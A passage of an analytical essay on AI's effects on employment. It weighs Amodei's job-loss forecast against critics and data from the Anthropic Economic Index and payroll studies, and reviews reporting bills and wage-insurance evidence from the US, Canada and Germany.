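Automation may improve the lawyer's or engineer's product as well as make it cheaper, a possibility the calculation so far leaves out. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes this point in a reply to Amodei's remark (*The Last Ten Per Cent*). He draws on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, in which production depends on several essential steps and one weak step reduces the value of the whole.

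Suppose a job has three steps, and each goes right 90% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If AI takes over two of the steps and never fails at them, the success rate rises to 90%. The worker's care on the remaining step also makes more difference, because improving that step from 90% to 95% now raises the job's success rate by five percentage points instead of four.

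Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply this reasoning to workers who divide a fixed amount of time between essential tasks. A lawyer who no longer has to review documents can give more thought to strategy, and a radiologist can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Workers then need not spend all their freed time serving ten times as many customers, and a better service may attract new customers even at the old price. Employment could therefore be higher than in the table.

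Gans does not conclude that such jobs are safe. Once full automation becomes realistic, the employer could replace the worker, so the effect on wages is hard to predict even if the worker is contributing more than ever. Automating one task also changes the return from automating the next, so firms may adopt several tools at once, and a job could change suddenly after years of apparent stability.

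Pay and employment also depend on which tasks are automated, so the 90% figure alone is not enough to predict either. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) examines how much expertise the remaining tasks require. Gans illustrates this approach with an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left with exceptions and client problems, which fewer people can handle, so wages may rise while employment falls. If technology instead removes the most demanding part of a job, more people can do what is left, so employment may rise while wages fall.

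Some workers can be worse off even when their occupation grows. Lichtenberg points out that more demand for legal services would help the partners of a large law firm but not the first-year associates who used to review documents, and Amodei's forecast is about junior staff like these.

### The case of bank tellers

Bank tellers are a useful test because cash machines took over much of their routine work. Gans cites two 2015 accounts, by the economists David Autor and James Bessen. Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an urban US branch fell from 20 to 13. But branches had become cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%, so the number of urban tellers fell by only about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). If branches stand for output, this implies an elasticity of roughly 0.8. Nationwide, the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010.

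It then fell to around 350,000 by 2023, as customers moved to online and mobile banking. Automation did the occupation little harm for a long time before its steep decline, as Amodei's argument would suggest.

The teller example fits Amodei's argument only loosely, however. Cash machines did far less than 90% of a teller's job, and banks opened branches partly because deregulation allowed them to. Teller jobs later declined because customers stopped coming to the branch and needed fewer of the teller's remaining tasks done, whereas Amodei describes machines learning to do the remaining tasks. AI could also reduce demand in this way. A person who gets legal advice from a chatbot may never become a client of the lawyer whose judgment was supposed to be the bottleneck.

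The other difference is that Amodei expects AI to leave workers much less time to adjust than bank tellers had. Three decades passed between the spread of cash machines and the sharp fall in teller numbers, long enough for most tellers to retire or change jobs.

### Where people might go next

Chang asked what people would be doing in five years. In *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei names three possibilities and says none is guaranteed:

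- making and building things in the physical world;
- work that depends on human relationships, because at least some people will want to deal with a person;
- directing AI systems so that they follow someone's values and intentions, although he doesn't know how "thin" or "thick" this role will be.

He had been more doubtful about the first two in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His sister Daniela was more hopeful in the interview. She expects AI to take over much of medical diagnosis while doctors concentrate on examining and talking with patients, because an AI "can't have a bedside manner". But Amodei reported in January that when his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found Claude's bedside manner better than her care providers'.

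In the extended interview, Amodei also calls the task ahead a "matching problem", meaning that displaced workers have to find the new jobs quickly enough. This is hard to reconcile with his description of AI as a general labor substitute, since matching helps little if AI can do the new jobs too. Autor and Thompson consider that possibility and argue that if labor were no longer scarce, social organization, income distribution and democratic stability would be threatened.

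### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is Amodei's best-known critic on jobs. In June 2025 he said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says (Fortune, 2025). Chang asked Amodei about a more specific objection from Huang, that Amodei confuses tasks with jobs. On this view, a job has a purpose that its tasks serve, so AI can take over many of the tasks and the worker will still be needed. Huang says AI is creating jobs and that people who claim otherwise are scaring the public.

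In an interview that Ma (2026) covered, Huang granted that those who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to help, but he criticized overconfident chief executives and worried about shortages in critical jobs. He also called it "too lazy" for executives to blame their layoffs on AI (Schwartz (2026), in *I think the narrative that connects AI to job loss*). Even if Huang is right about the cause of present layoffs, Amodei could be right about later ones, and Amodei agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing many workers yet.

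Amodei replied that he had spent about five pages of *The Adolescence of Technology* on the difference between tasks and jobs. The 90% argument depends on this difference, since people prosper only because some tasks remain for them. The two men disagree instead about whether such tasks will always remain. Amodei doubts they will, because each new model can do some of what the last one could not.

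The evidence so far supports Huang's description of the present. Anthropic's Peter McCrory wrote in July 2026 that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs. Complex work still needs people to direct the systems and catch their errors. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also found that users with more expertise in their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes. AI had therefore not fully automated these occupations by mid-2026, though later models may still be able to do the remaining tasks.

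### Are the warnings marketing?

Within days of the original forecast, CNN (2025) also charged that the warnings advertise Anthropic's products, noting that Amodei "is also a salesman". It argued that if the head of a soda company announced that its soda was good enough to ruin the world economy, people would think he was lying or detached from reality. Employers may also see the claim that AI can do half of entry-level office work as a reason to buy AI products.

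Amodei told Chang that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing." He said he discusses possible remedies in every interview, but social media reduces his statements to three-second clips. In the essay, Amodei denies trying to be a "prophet of doom". He also rejects the view, popular in the AI industry, that the technology needs "better marketing". He says people are worried because the risks are real.

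Amodei's complaint about clips is partly fair. The Axios interview of May 2025 included the token tax, and his critics sometimes exaggerate the forecast. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026) reports that Huang called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", but Amodei's figure applied only to entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei also makes his forecast sound vaguer than it was. He told Chang that he had only ever meant to convey an order of magnitude, but in 2025 he gave a percentage, an unemployment range and a deadline.

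Commercial motives don't show whether the forecast is right, so it has to be judged by what happens to particular jobs. Warnings of job loss make Anthropic's models sound powerful, but they also invite taxes and regulation that would cost the company money. Critics have found a commercial motive for reassurance too. A May 26 Fortune headline, which Gans cites, linked the softer tone of Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to their companies' plans to go public. Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and has his own reasons to calm the public.

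### How to tell when a job is close to full automation

Employment figures alone can't distinguish partial from full automation. A job can shrink while people still do an essential part of it, because demand is inelastic, and it can grow until shortly before AI does everything. Evidence from inside firms would say more:

- **Does adding a person still help?** A firm could randomly assign similar work to AI alone and to AI with a worker. If the worker no longer improves quality or speed, the job is close to full automation. This is what Amodei thinks may be starting to happen with some engineers.
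- **How much work does AI finish alone?** A firm could track the share of cases, reports or software changes that no employee touches. It would need to measure errors too, since work that nobody checks may simply be worse.
- **What happens to hours when sales grow?** Under partial automation, more sales eventually require more human hours. If sales keep rising and hours approach zero, little of the job is left.
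- **Where do the workers go?** If programmers move into customer-facing roles, a fall in the number of "software engineers" partly reflects new job titles. Gans therefore wants data on vacancies for new specialist roles.

Gans would also measure how workers spend their time before and after a firm adopts AI, how good their remaining work is, and how intense the job becomes. Payroll records don't show most of this. For example, an engineer who spends less time on documentation and more on design may have the same pay and hours as before.

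Customer support is a good place to look first for jobs replaced by AI. In another Bloomberg interview, *Daniela Amodei on AI job displacement*, Anthropic's president said that replacement was a "tiny, tiny, tiny fraction" of AI use in 2025 and 2026, and occurred mostly in overseas customer support jobs. Older software was already automating those jobs before generative AI arrived. US employment statistics would miss most of these losses because the workers are abroad.

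## Measuring AI's effect on employment

In the essay, Amodei lists better measurement before any other proposal. He concedes that data collection can look inadequate for a problem this large, but he thinks governments are unlikely to make good policy without knowing what is happening to jobs. In the framework, Anthropic turns this proposal into four requests: more money for statistical agencies, regular surveys about AI, reporting duties for AI companies and employers, and a small government unit to interpret the results. The framework does not estimate their costs.

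### What new data would add

The US government collects a lot of data on jobs, but little of it connects employment to AI. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, records people's occupations but includes too few people to track a small group such as young programmers. Employers report their workers' pay to the states, but usually not their occupations. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI but does not routinely match the answers to data on hiring and pay.

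With more money, statistical agencies could survey more people and link the records they already hold. Liya Palagashvili of Mercatus, a think tank at George Mason University, asked for two such improvements at a Senate hearing on July 29, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She wants employers to add occupations to their wage records so researchers can see which jobs are growing or shrinking. She also wants business surveys matched to hiring and wage data so researchers can compare firms that use AI with firms that do not.

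Anthropic wants surveys about AI to cover things people can observe directly, such as how often and how intensively workers use it and how productive they are at each level of adoption. How much people use AI matters more than whether their employer has bought it. Companies would also have to report information that only they have. AI companies, including Anthropic, can see which tasks customers give their models, and employers know which vacancies they chose not to fill.

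The government unit would combine all of this. Anthropic wants it to stress-test the institutions that would have to absorb a shock and to flag early signs that a policy response is needed. Its precedent is the Council of Economic Advisers, a group of White House economists that Congress created to help with the transition after the Second World War. Anthropic does not specify which signs should lead to which responses, so the unit would have to work that out itself.

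### Bills that would make employers report

Two bills in the US Senate would require employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on November 5, 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter. The reports would count layoffs, unfilled positions, hiring and retraining due to AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. The Senate referred the bill to its labor committee, and it appears to have gone no further.

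The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which the Indiana Republican Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, is broader. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys and set up an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department, which would do some of the work Anthropic proposes for its government unit. Employers could choose whether to share data on their AI use, but would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Banks and his Democratic co-sponsor John Hickenlooper promoted the bill at the July hearing, but it does not appear to have advanced since. As of early December 2026, employers therefore had no federal duty to disclose AI-related layoffs.

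Both houses of New York's legislature approved a bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Its sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

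The value of such reports depends on what counts as a job lost to AI. A company that adopts AI while its sales are falling could plausibly attribute job cuts to either. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, urged senators to set common definitions for this reason. A reporting requirement that covers only mass layoffs would also miss companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, and most of the change so far seems to have come through slower hiring. The Hawley-Warner bill would capture more of this change because it also counts unfilled positions.

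### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

Anthropic contributes to this measurement through its Economic Index. Claude matches users' conversations to tasks in the O*NET database. It also labels conversations as automation if the user hands the task over, or augmentation if the user works on it with Claude, although some fit neither label. Anthropic then estimates each occupation's share of Claude use by adding up the tasks that belong to it.

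Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also use the index in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) to test whether employment falls more where AI substitutes for workers. They note that the data released in March 2025 covered only Anthropic's consumer apps, while later releases also cover businesses that connect Claude to their own software. The change matters because these businesses can have Claude do a task without a person in the conversation.

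Anthropic accepts that data from one company "cannot tell the whole story". The index leaves out use of competitors' models. If programmers favor Claude and lawyers favor another product, the index will exaggerate how much AI affects programming compared with law. Claude's share of some task may also grow because Anthropic won customers from a rival, even if total AI use has not changed.

The index also counts tasks, not workers. When a shop owner asks Claude to draft a contract, the conversation counts toward legal work, though the owner might not have hired a lawyer otherwise. Anthropic cannot see whether anyone used the contract or whether a law firm later hired fewer people. Researchers have to combine the index with employment data to learn about the effect on hiring.

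### What the studies have found so far

In a 2026 study that the company cites in the framework, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined the index with the Current Population Survey. They count a task as exposed if a language model could in theory at least double its speed and people already use Claude for it at work. Automated use counts fully, augmented use counts half, and each task is weighted by the working time it takes. A job with four equally long tasks, one automated, one augmented and two untouched, would score 37.5%. Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, score zero.

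Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among workers with an exposure score of zero. The gap between the groups had increased slightly since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the smallest difference they could have detected was about one percentage point. Since the exposed group is a quarter of the workforce, AI could have added nearly a quarter of a point to the national unemployment rate without their detecting it.

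The study found tentative signs that hiring of young workers had slowed. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations exposed to AI at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. The study found no such drop among older workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the same pattern more clearly in payroll records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with over 26 million US workers. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), compared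 with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers find no widespread job displacement across the economy.

Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Young people's employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use Claude for automation. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff.

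Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their results are reasons for caution. Without controls, young people's employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to nine points and leaves it only weakly significant. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI may be affecting them in particular because it is good at the work they do. Exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP records. But the gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

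The two studies are compatible, because hiring can slow in exposed occupations without raising unemployment there. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, and many new graduates have never had one, so they aren't counted under any occupation. Others stay in education or stop looking for work, so they aren't counted as unemployed. Unemployment among recent graduates in general did rise, by 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

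### Does McCrory's finding contradict Amodei's forecast?

In July 2026, McCrory published an essay on X that drew together 18 months of Anthropic's economic research. He concluded that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Lichtenberg reports that job openings roughly matched the number of unemployed people. An updated comparison again showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, adds that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that workers were not changing occupations faster than before. Yet McCrory estimated that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025.

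McCrory accepted that hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI had weakened, but he thought it hard to separate AI's effect from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, tighter monetary policy and remote work. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

All of this is consistent with Amodei's statement in January that AI was probably not yet displacing many workers. His forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment runs to May 2030, while McCrory's outlook ends in July 2027. If both are right, unemployment would have to rise from about 4% to at least 10% in the 34 months between those dates. That would be fast, but unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% during the Great Recession of 2007–2009.

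McCrory and Amodei differ more on what the evidence so far implies. McCrory stresses that AI rewards expertise and still needs people to direct it, while Amodei expects this to be temporary. Lichtenberg thinks McCrory's data undermine both the size and the timing of Amodei's original forecast. The data do count against the earliest dates, but they are little help in estimating the size of later job losses, which depend on models that do not exist yet.

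Amodei's other forecast, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, would require a much faster change than the current one. The gap in the ADP data widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026, and at that pace it would reach about 36% in May 2030. The comparison is rough because the gap measures young people's employment in exposed occupations relative to other occupations, not the number of entry-level jobs lost.

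### Why the unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger

Anthropic gives an unemployment rate of roughly 5% for Tier 1, but it probably does not mean governments to wait for that rate before they start, because it calls the tier the "baseline economy". US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so none of the tiers would apply yet if the figures were taken literally. The rate matters more for Tier 2, whose much larger programs would start at about 10% unemployment.

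The unemployment rate can mislead. For example, suppose a town has a labor force of 1,000, with 960 people in equally paid jobs and 40 looking for work. In each case below, the town's total pay falls by 6.25%.

| What happens | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces 60 workers, who all look for new jobs | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| AI replaces 60 workers, and 45 of them stop looking | 900 | 55 | 5.8% |
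| Employers use AI instead of replacing 60 retirees, and the 60 graduates they would have hired stay in education | 900 | 40 | 4.3% |
| AI lowers the pay of 300 workers by 20%, and nobody loses a job | 960 | 40 | 4.0% |
| A recession unrelated to AI costs 60 workers their jobs, and they all look for new ones | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |

A government that waited for 10% unemployment would act in the recession and in the case of mass layoffs due to AI, which both produce that rate, but not in the other three cases where AI harms employment. One of those three, slower hiring of graduates, is the closest to the Stanford findings and barely changes the unemployment rate.

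The November figures show why officials should look beyond the headline unemployment rate. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell by a tenth of a point, although employers cut 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. Over the past year, the labor force shrank by 1 million. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million. If another million had been looking for work, the rate would have been about 4.6%. The rate also doesn't measure pay, which fell in real terms because hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%.

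These figures are not evidence that AI is displacing workers. People also leave the labor force to retire, study or care for relatives. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job have one. Early estimates can also change considerably. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September job growth from 60,000 to 3,000.

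The choice of threshold is partly political. A bill that Senate Democrats introduced in October 2026 would start longer unemployment benefits at 8.5% unemployment instead of 10% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A lower threshold would bring help sooner in any downturn, but it would not make the unemployment rate a better indicator of the cause.

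Comparing workers who are exposed to AI with those who aren't, as Massenkoff and McCrory do, would better identify the cause of a rise in unemployment. If unemployment rises equally in both groups, an ordinary recession is the more likely explanation, while a rise only among exposed workers points to AI. But other shocks can also affect the groups differently. In the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among less exposed workers, who more often work in person. A severe AI shock could also spread to unexposed workers as people who lost their jobs spent less in shops and restaurants, and the gap between the groups would then understate AI's effect on unemployment.

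## Wage insurance for workers who take lower-paid jobs

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one some or all of the difference in pay. It is one of the measures Amodei and Anthropic would adopt now, before anyone knows how much work AI will displace. Unemployment insurance mainly pays people while they are out of work, so someone who accepts a lower-paid job loses the benefit and still earns less than before. Wage insurance gives people more reason to return to work early and supports them while they gain experience in a new field.

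Almost no private market exists for wage insurance. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) suggests this is partly because the people most likely to buy it would be those who expect to lose their jobs. AI could make this problem worse, since employees may notice before insurers do that a model can do their work.

### What Amodei and Anthropic propose

Amodei explains in a footnote that wage insurance would pay people "the difference between their new and old salaries", as an extra incentive to change jobs and start training for a new career ladder. He mentions no time limit or cap, possibly because the footnote is only one sentence long.

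Anthropic is more careful in its framework, where the Tier 1 version of wage insurance is time-limited, capped and funded by the government. Tier 3 would raise the caps and extend the duration. Anthropic doesn't specify what share of the pay gap the insurance would cover, how large the caps would be or how many years the payments would last.

If a worker's salary falls from $60,000 to $45,000, Amodei's version of wage insurance pays the full $15,000 difference each year. A rule that covers half the gap pays $7,500 a year, for a total income of $52,500. If those payments are capped at a total of $10,000, as they were in a former US scheme, they end after 16 months.

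The table compares the proposals with three schemes that governments have tried. The last column gives the first year's payment to this worker, before any cap.

| Version | Share of the pay gap | Duration | First-year payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | All | Not specified | $15,000 |
| Framework, Tier 1 | Not specified | Limited, length not specified | – |
| Framework, Tier 3 | Not specified | Longer than in Tier 1 | – |
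| Former US scheme | 50% | Up to two years | $7,500 |
| Canadian trial | 75% | Two years | $11,250 |
| German scheme | 50%, then 30% | Two years | $7,500 |

### Why the share matters

If the scheme covers a share *s* of the gap, a worker who used to earn *w₀* and now earns a lower wage *w* has a total income of *w* + *s*(*w₀* − *w*). Suppose the worker in the example won't take a job that leaves them with less than $52,500. They would turn down the $45,000 job without wage insurance, but accept it if half the gap were covered. Wage insurance therefore lowers the reservation wage, which is the lowest wage a person will accept. It also gives people a reason to search harder, because a job offer is worth more to them.

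Covering the whole gap also weakens the worker's incentive to find a better-paid job. Under the formula, each extra dollar of pay below the old salary raises the worker's income by only 1 − *s* dollars, which is 50 cents if the scheme covers half the gap and nothing if it covers all of it. Under Amodei's version, a $30,000 job and a $45,000 job would both leave the worker with $60,000. The worker might as well take the easier job, and an employer who knew this could offer less. A time limit reduces this problem because the worker eventually has to live on the wage alone.

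### The former US scheme

The United States had a small wage insurance scheme for older workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It was called Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA) and belonged to a larger program whose main benefits were retraining and longer unemployment insurance. Hyman and colleagues give its main terms:

- Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job.
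- The new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year.
- The government paid half of the difference in pay for up to two years.
- Total payments could not exceed $10,000.

Virginia Works' *Quick overview for RTAA final rule* (2024) adds that the new job had to be full-time, or more than 20 hours a week for people in approved full-time training. Workers could not go back to the firm that had laid them off. The two years began when a worker found a job or ran out of unemployment insurance, whichever came first. A long search therefore shortened the payment period but did not automatically disqualify the worker.

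More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. A termination clause in the trade law took effect on July 1, 2022, and the Labor Department has since been unable to accept new petitions, according to the State of Connecticut's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance (RTAA)*. Only people who lost their jobs before that date can still qualify.

### What the US study found

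Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to estimate the scheme's effects. They linked trade petitions to Census Bureau records on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Workers who lose their jobs just before and just after turning 50 should have similar prospects, so a sudden jump in employment at 50 suggests that wage insurance caused it. They excluded people who turned 50 soon after their layoff, because those workers became eligible partway through.

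Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To separate this effect from that of wage insurance, Hyman and colleagues also compared workers just over and just under 50 whose firms had been refused trade assistance. Two years after the layoff, employment at approved firms was 8.8 percentage points higher among workers just over 50 than among those just under, while at refused firms it was 7.7 points lower. The difference, 16.5 points, is the estimated effect of wage insurance on employment two years after the layoff.

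Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner than those just too young to qualify, who went 18 months without work on average. Eligible workers also earned $18,260 (27%) more over four years, not counting the insurance payments.

Much of the $18,260 comes from the comparison with refused firms. A chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a short summary of the study, shows that after four years, workers at those firms who were just over the age limit had earned roughly $14,000 less than those just under it. The gain at approved firms was therefore only about $4,000. The other $14,000 comes from assuming that, without wage insurance, workers just over the limit at approved firms would have fallen behind by the same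 amount.

Hyman and colleagues test this assumption well by looking at age 55, when disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment among workers at approved firms fell at 55 by about as much as it fell at 50 among workers at refused firms. The assumption is therefore reasonable, but the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The study offers less support for Amodei's hope that people will start new careers. Among workers just too young to qualify who found work, about 63% had changed industry within three years, and eligible workers were no more likely to do so. Eligible workers' pay didn't grow faster either. The economists note that 50 is late to start a new career, and that younger workers might respond more strongly.

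Eligible workers' new jobs did not pay noticeably less, even though wage insurance should make people willing to accept lower pay. Hyman and colleagues think this is because eligible workers found jobs sooner, and wage offers tend to fall the longer someone is out of work. In their model, wage insurance reduces time without work in either case, but the reduction is about 40% smaller if offers stay constant. If AI makes old skills lose value faster, returning to work quickly could matter even more.

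### Did the scheme pay for itself?

In the framework, Anthropic cites the study as evidence that lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue can pay for wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government saved $10,818 per eligible worker over four years before program costs, slightly more than half from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from income tax on higher earnings. They put the likely cost per eligible worker at about $2,970 in payments and $149 in administration, for a net saving of roughly $7,700. They also find a net saving when they include only workers at approved firms.

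A general scheme would probably save less on unemployment benefits than the trade program, because most states normally pay them for 26 weeks, while workers in the trade program could receive them for up to three years if they retrained. If someone's benefits end after six months, the government saves nothing on them when that person returns to work after 15 months instead of 18.

The extra tax revenue alone would still cover the cost if earnings rose by $18,260. But if they rose by only $4,000, the economists' 19.3% tax rate would bring in about $800, and the scheme would lose money. The trade program probably paid for itself, but it is much less certain that wage insurance in general would.

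RTAA's results might also not hold in a larger program. Fewer than 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for RTAA, so it could hardly affect the wider labor market. In a national scheme, subsidized applicants might take jobs that other people would have filled, and employers might offer lower wages. Hyman and colleagues exclude both effects from their calculation.

### Why the results in Canada and Germany were weaker

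Canada tested wage insurance in a randomized trial, which Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (2001) evaluated in *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers*. The trial mainly aimed to help displaced workers find new jobs faster, according to *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*, a review by SRDC, which ran the trial. It offered workers in five cities 75% of the difference between their old and new pay for two years, a higher share than in the US. The effects were modest. Few people received the supplement, partly because they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Bloom and colleagues concluded from a follow-up survey that the main obstacle was finding suitable full-time work in time.

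Germany's scheme, Entgeltsicherung ("pay protection"), was for displaced workers aged 50 or over. It covered half of the gap in the first year and 30% in the second, but people had to apply before starting the new job. Hyman and colleagues cite several studies from 2006 that compared how employment changed for eligible and ineligible workers and found minimal effects. These studies also identified obstacles, such as job agencies that paid little attention to programs for older workers and the difficulty of getting approval for jobs outside collective wage agreements. Hyman and colleagues also cite a 2016 study in which Gesine Stephan and co-authors told job seekers about the scheme. This made more people aware of it, but few more used it, so estimates of its effect on employment were too imprecise to show whether it worked.

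Hyman and colleagues think these entry rules may explain why the US results were better. More than 30% of the eligible American workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks to do so, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded them. Before 2009, a pilot version of the US scheme had the same deadline and reached few people, but this may also be because many workers had not heard of it and those who joined had to give up training.

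Another Canadian program, the Self-Sufficiency Project, also supports this explanation. It gave people a year to find full-time work and covered half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark rather than their old pay. According to Hyman and colleagues, its effects were very similar to those of the US scheme, and it also paid for itself.

Research methods may also explain part of the difference, since the Canadian trial was small and the German estimates are too noisy to rule out a useful effect. Together, the studies suggest that wage insurance can fail because people don't know about it or can't qualify in time. Anthropic has not yet proposed rules on either point.

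### Would it work for young and white-collar workers?

There are some reasons to expect similar results outside the trade program. Hyman and colleagues found that the effect did not differ significantly by sex, race, education or local unemployment. The program also covered suppliers and customers of firms that foreign competition had hurt, including some service firms.

But the study's estimates apply to people around 50 whose earlier pay averaged about $48,000 a year. Any harm from AI so far seems to have come mainly through slower hiring of young people, and graduates who cannot find a first job have no previous salary to insure. Even graduates who lose an entry-level job would receive payments based on a starting salary, which does not reflect the raises they could have expected.

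Experienced office workers, by contrast, often earn too much to qualify. A programmer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing from RTAA, because it excluded people earning more than $50,000 in their new job. Without that limit, RTAA would have paid half the gap, or $25,000 a year, and the programmer would have reached the $10,000 cap in less than five months. Higher limits would fix this, but much of the money would then go to people who still earn more than most.

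The government would also have to decide which job losses qualify. Investigators in the trade program had to determine whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs, and they often had to use their own judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. A program limited to workers displaced by AI would face the same problem. Covering all displaced workers would avoid it but cost more.

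### Plans for a national program

Robert Litan, an economist at the Brookings Institution, has supported wage insurance for about 40 years. In *Wage insurance*, Litan (2016) presented it as a policy that both parties could accept. In October 2026 he published a costed plan for workers displaced by AI, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Many earlier US proposals resembled RTAA in their duration, their caps and the share of lost wages they would have replaced, but some would have included far more workers.

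At RTAA's average payment of $5,600, covering a million people would cost about $5.6 billion before any savings. Under Amodei's version, covering a million workers with the $15,000 pay cut in the example would cost about $15 billion a year.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, oppose a large expansion of support for workers, including income supplements. They argue that such programs have failed before and could leave millions idle. The Canadian and German results lend some support to the claim about past failures. But the concern about idleness fits wage insurance poorly, because people have to work to receive it, and in the US it increased employment.

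### If pay falls for good or there are no jobs

Temporary wage insurance works best when a worker's pay recovers before the payments end. In the US study, workers just under the age limit who found jobs initially earned about 38% less than before the layoff. In their last full quarter of work on record, they still earned roughly 17% less than the average before layoffs. Many people's income could therefore drop sharply when a two-year scheme's payments end.

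AI could lower pay across whole occupations, as in the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economic model, and more displaced workers would then take lower-paid jobs. Wage insurance covers only displaced workers, so people who kept their jobs at lower pay would get nothing from it.

The framework is inconsistent about how much old salaries should matter when displacement lasts for years. Anthropic thinks unemployment benefits should then move toward a common floor, because paying people in proportion to their old salaries becomes harder to justify as fair or affordable. Yet it would make wage insurance more generous in Tier 3, and wage insurance also pays more to people who used to earn more. An old salary is a useful benchmark for someone who may earn that much again, but it is less useful if AI has permanently lowered the value of the work.

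Wage insurance pays nothing to workers who don't find a new job. In the US study, eligible workers were no more likely than others to find work at some point within four years, and about a fifth of those just under the age limit found no work in that time. Wage insurance shortened the search for people who would have found a job anyway, so those who find none would need other income support.

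## Tax credits for keeping workers, and rules on the pace of job loss

Wage insurance helps people only after they lose a job, while a retention tax credit is meant to prevent the layoff by cutting the employer's taxes. Amodei suggests such incentives in a single clause of the essay and leaves the design open. Anthropic is more specific in the framework, which puts the credits in Tier 1. They would last several years and go to companies that adopt AI and move workers into "substantially different roles", but not to companies that keep staff in their old jobs.

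If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives that control how fast firms displace workers. The essay has no equivalent rules.

### How a credit changes an employer's decision

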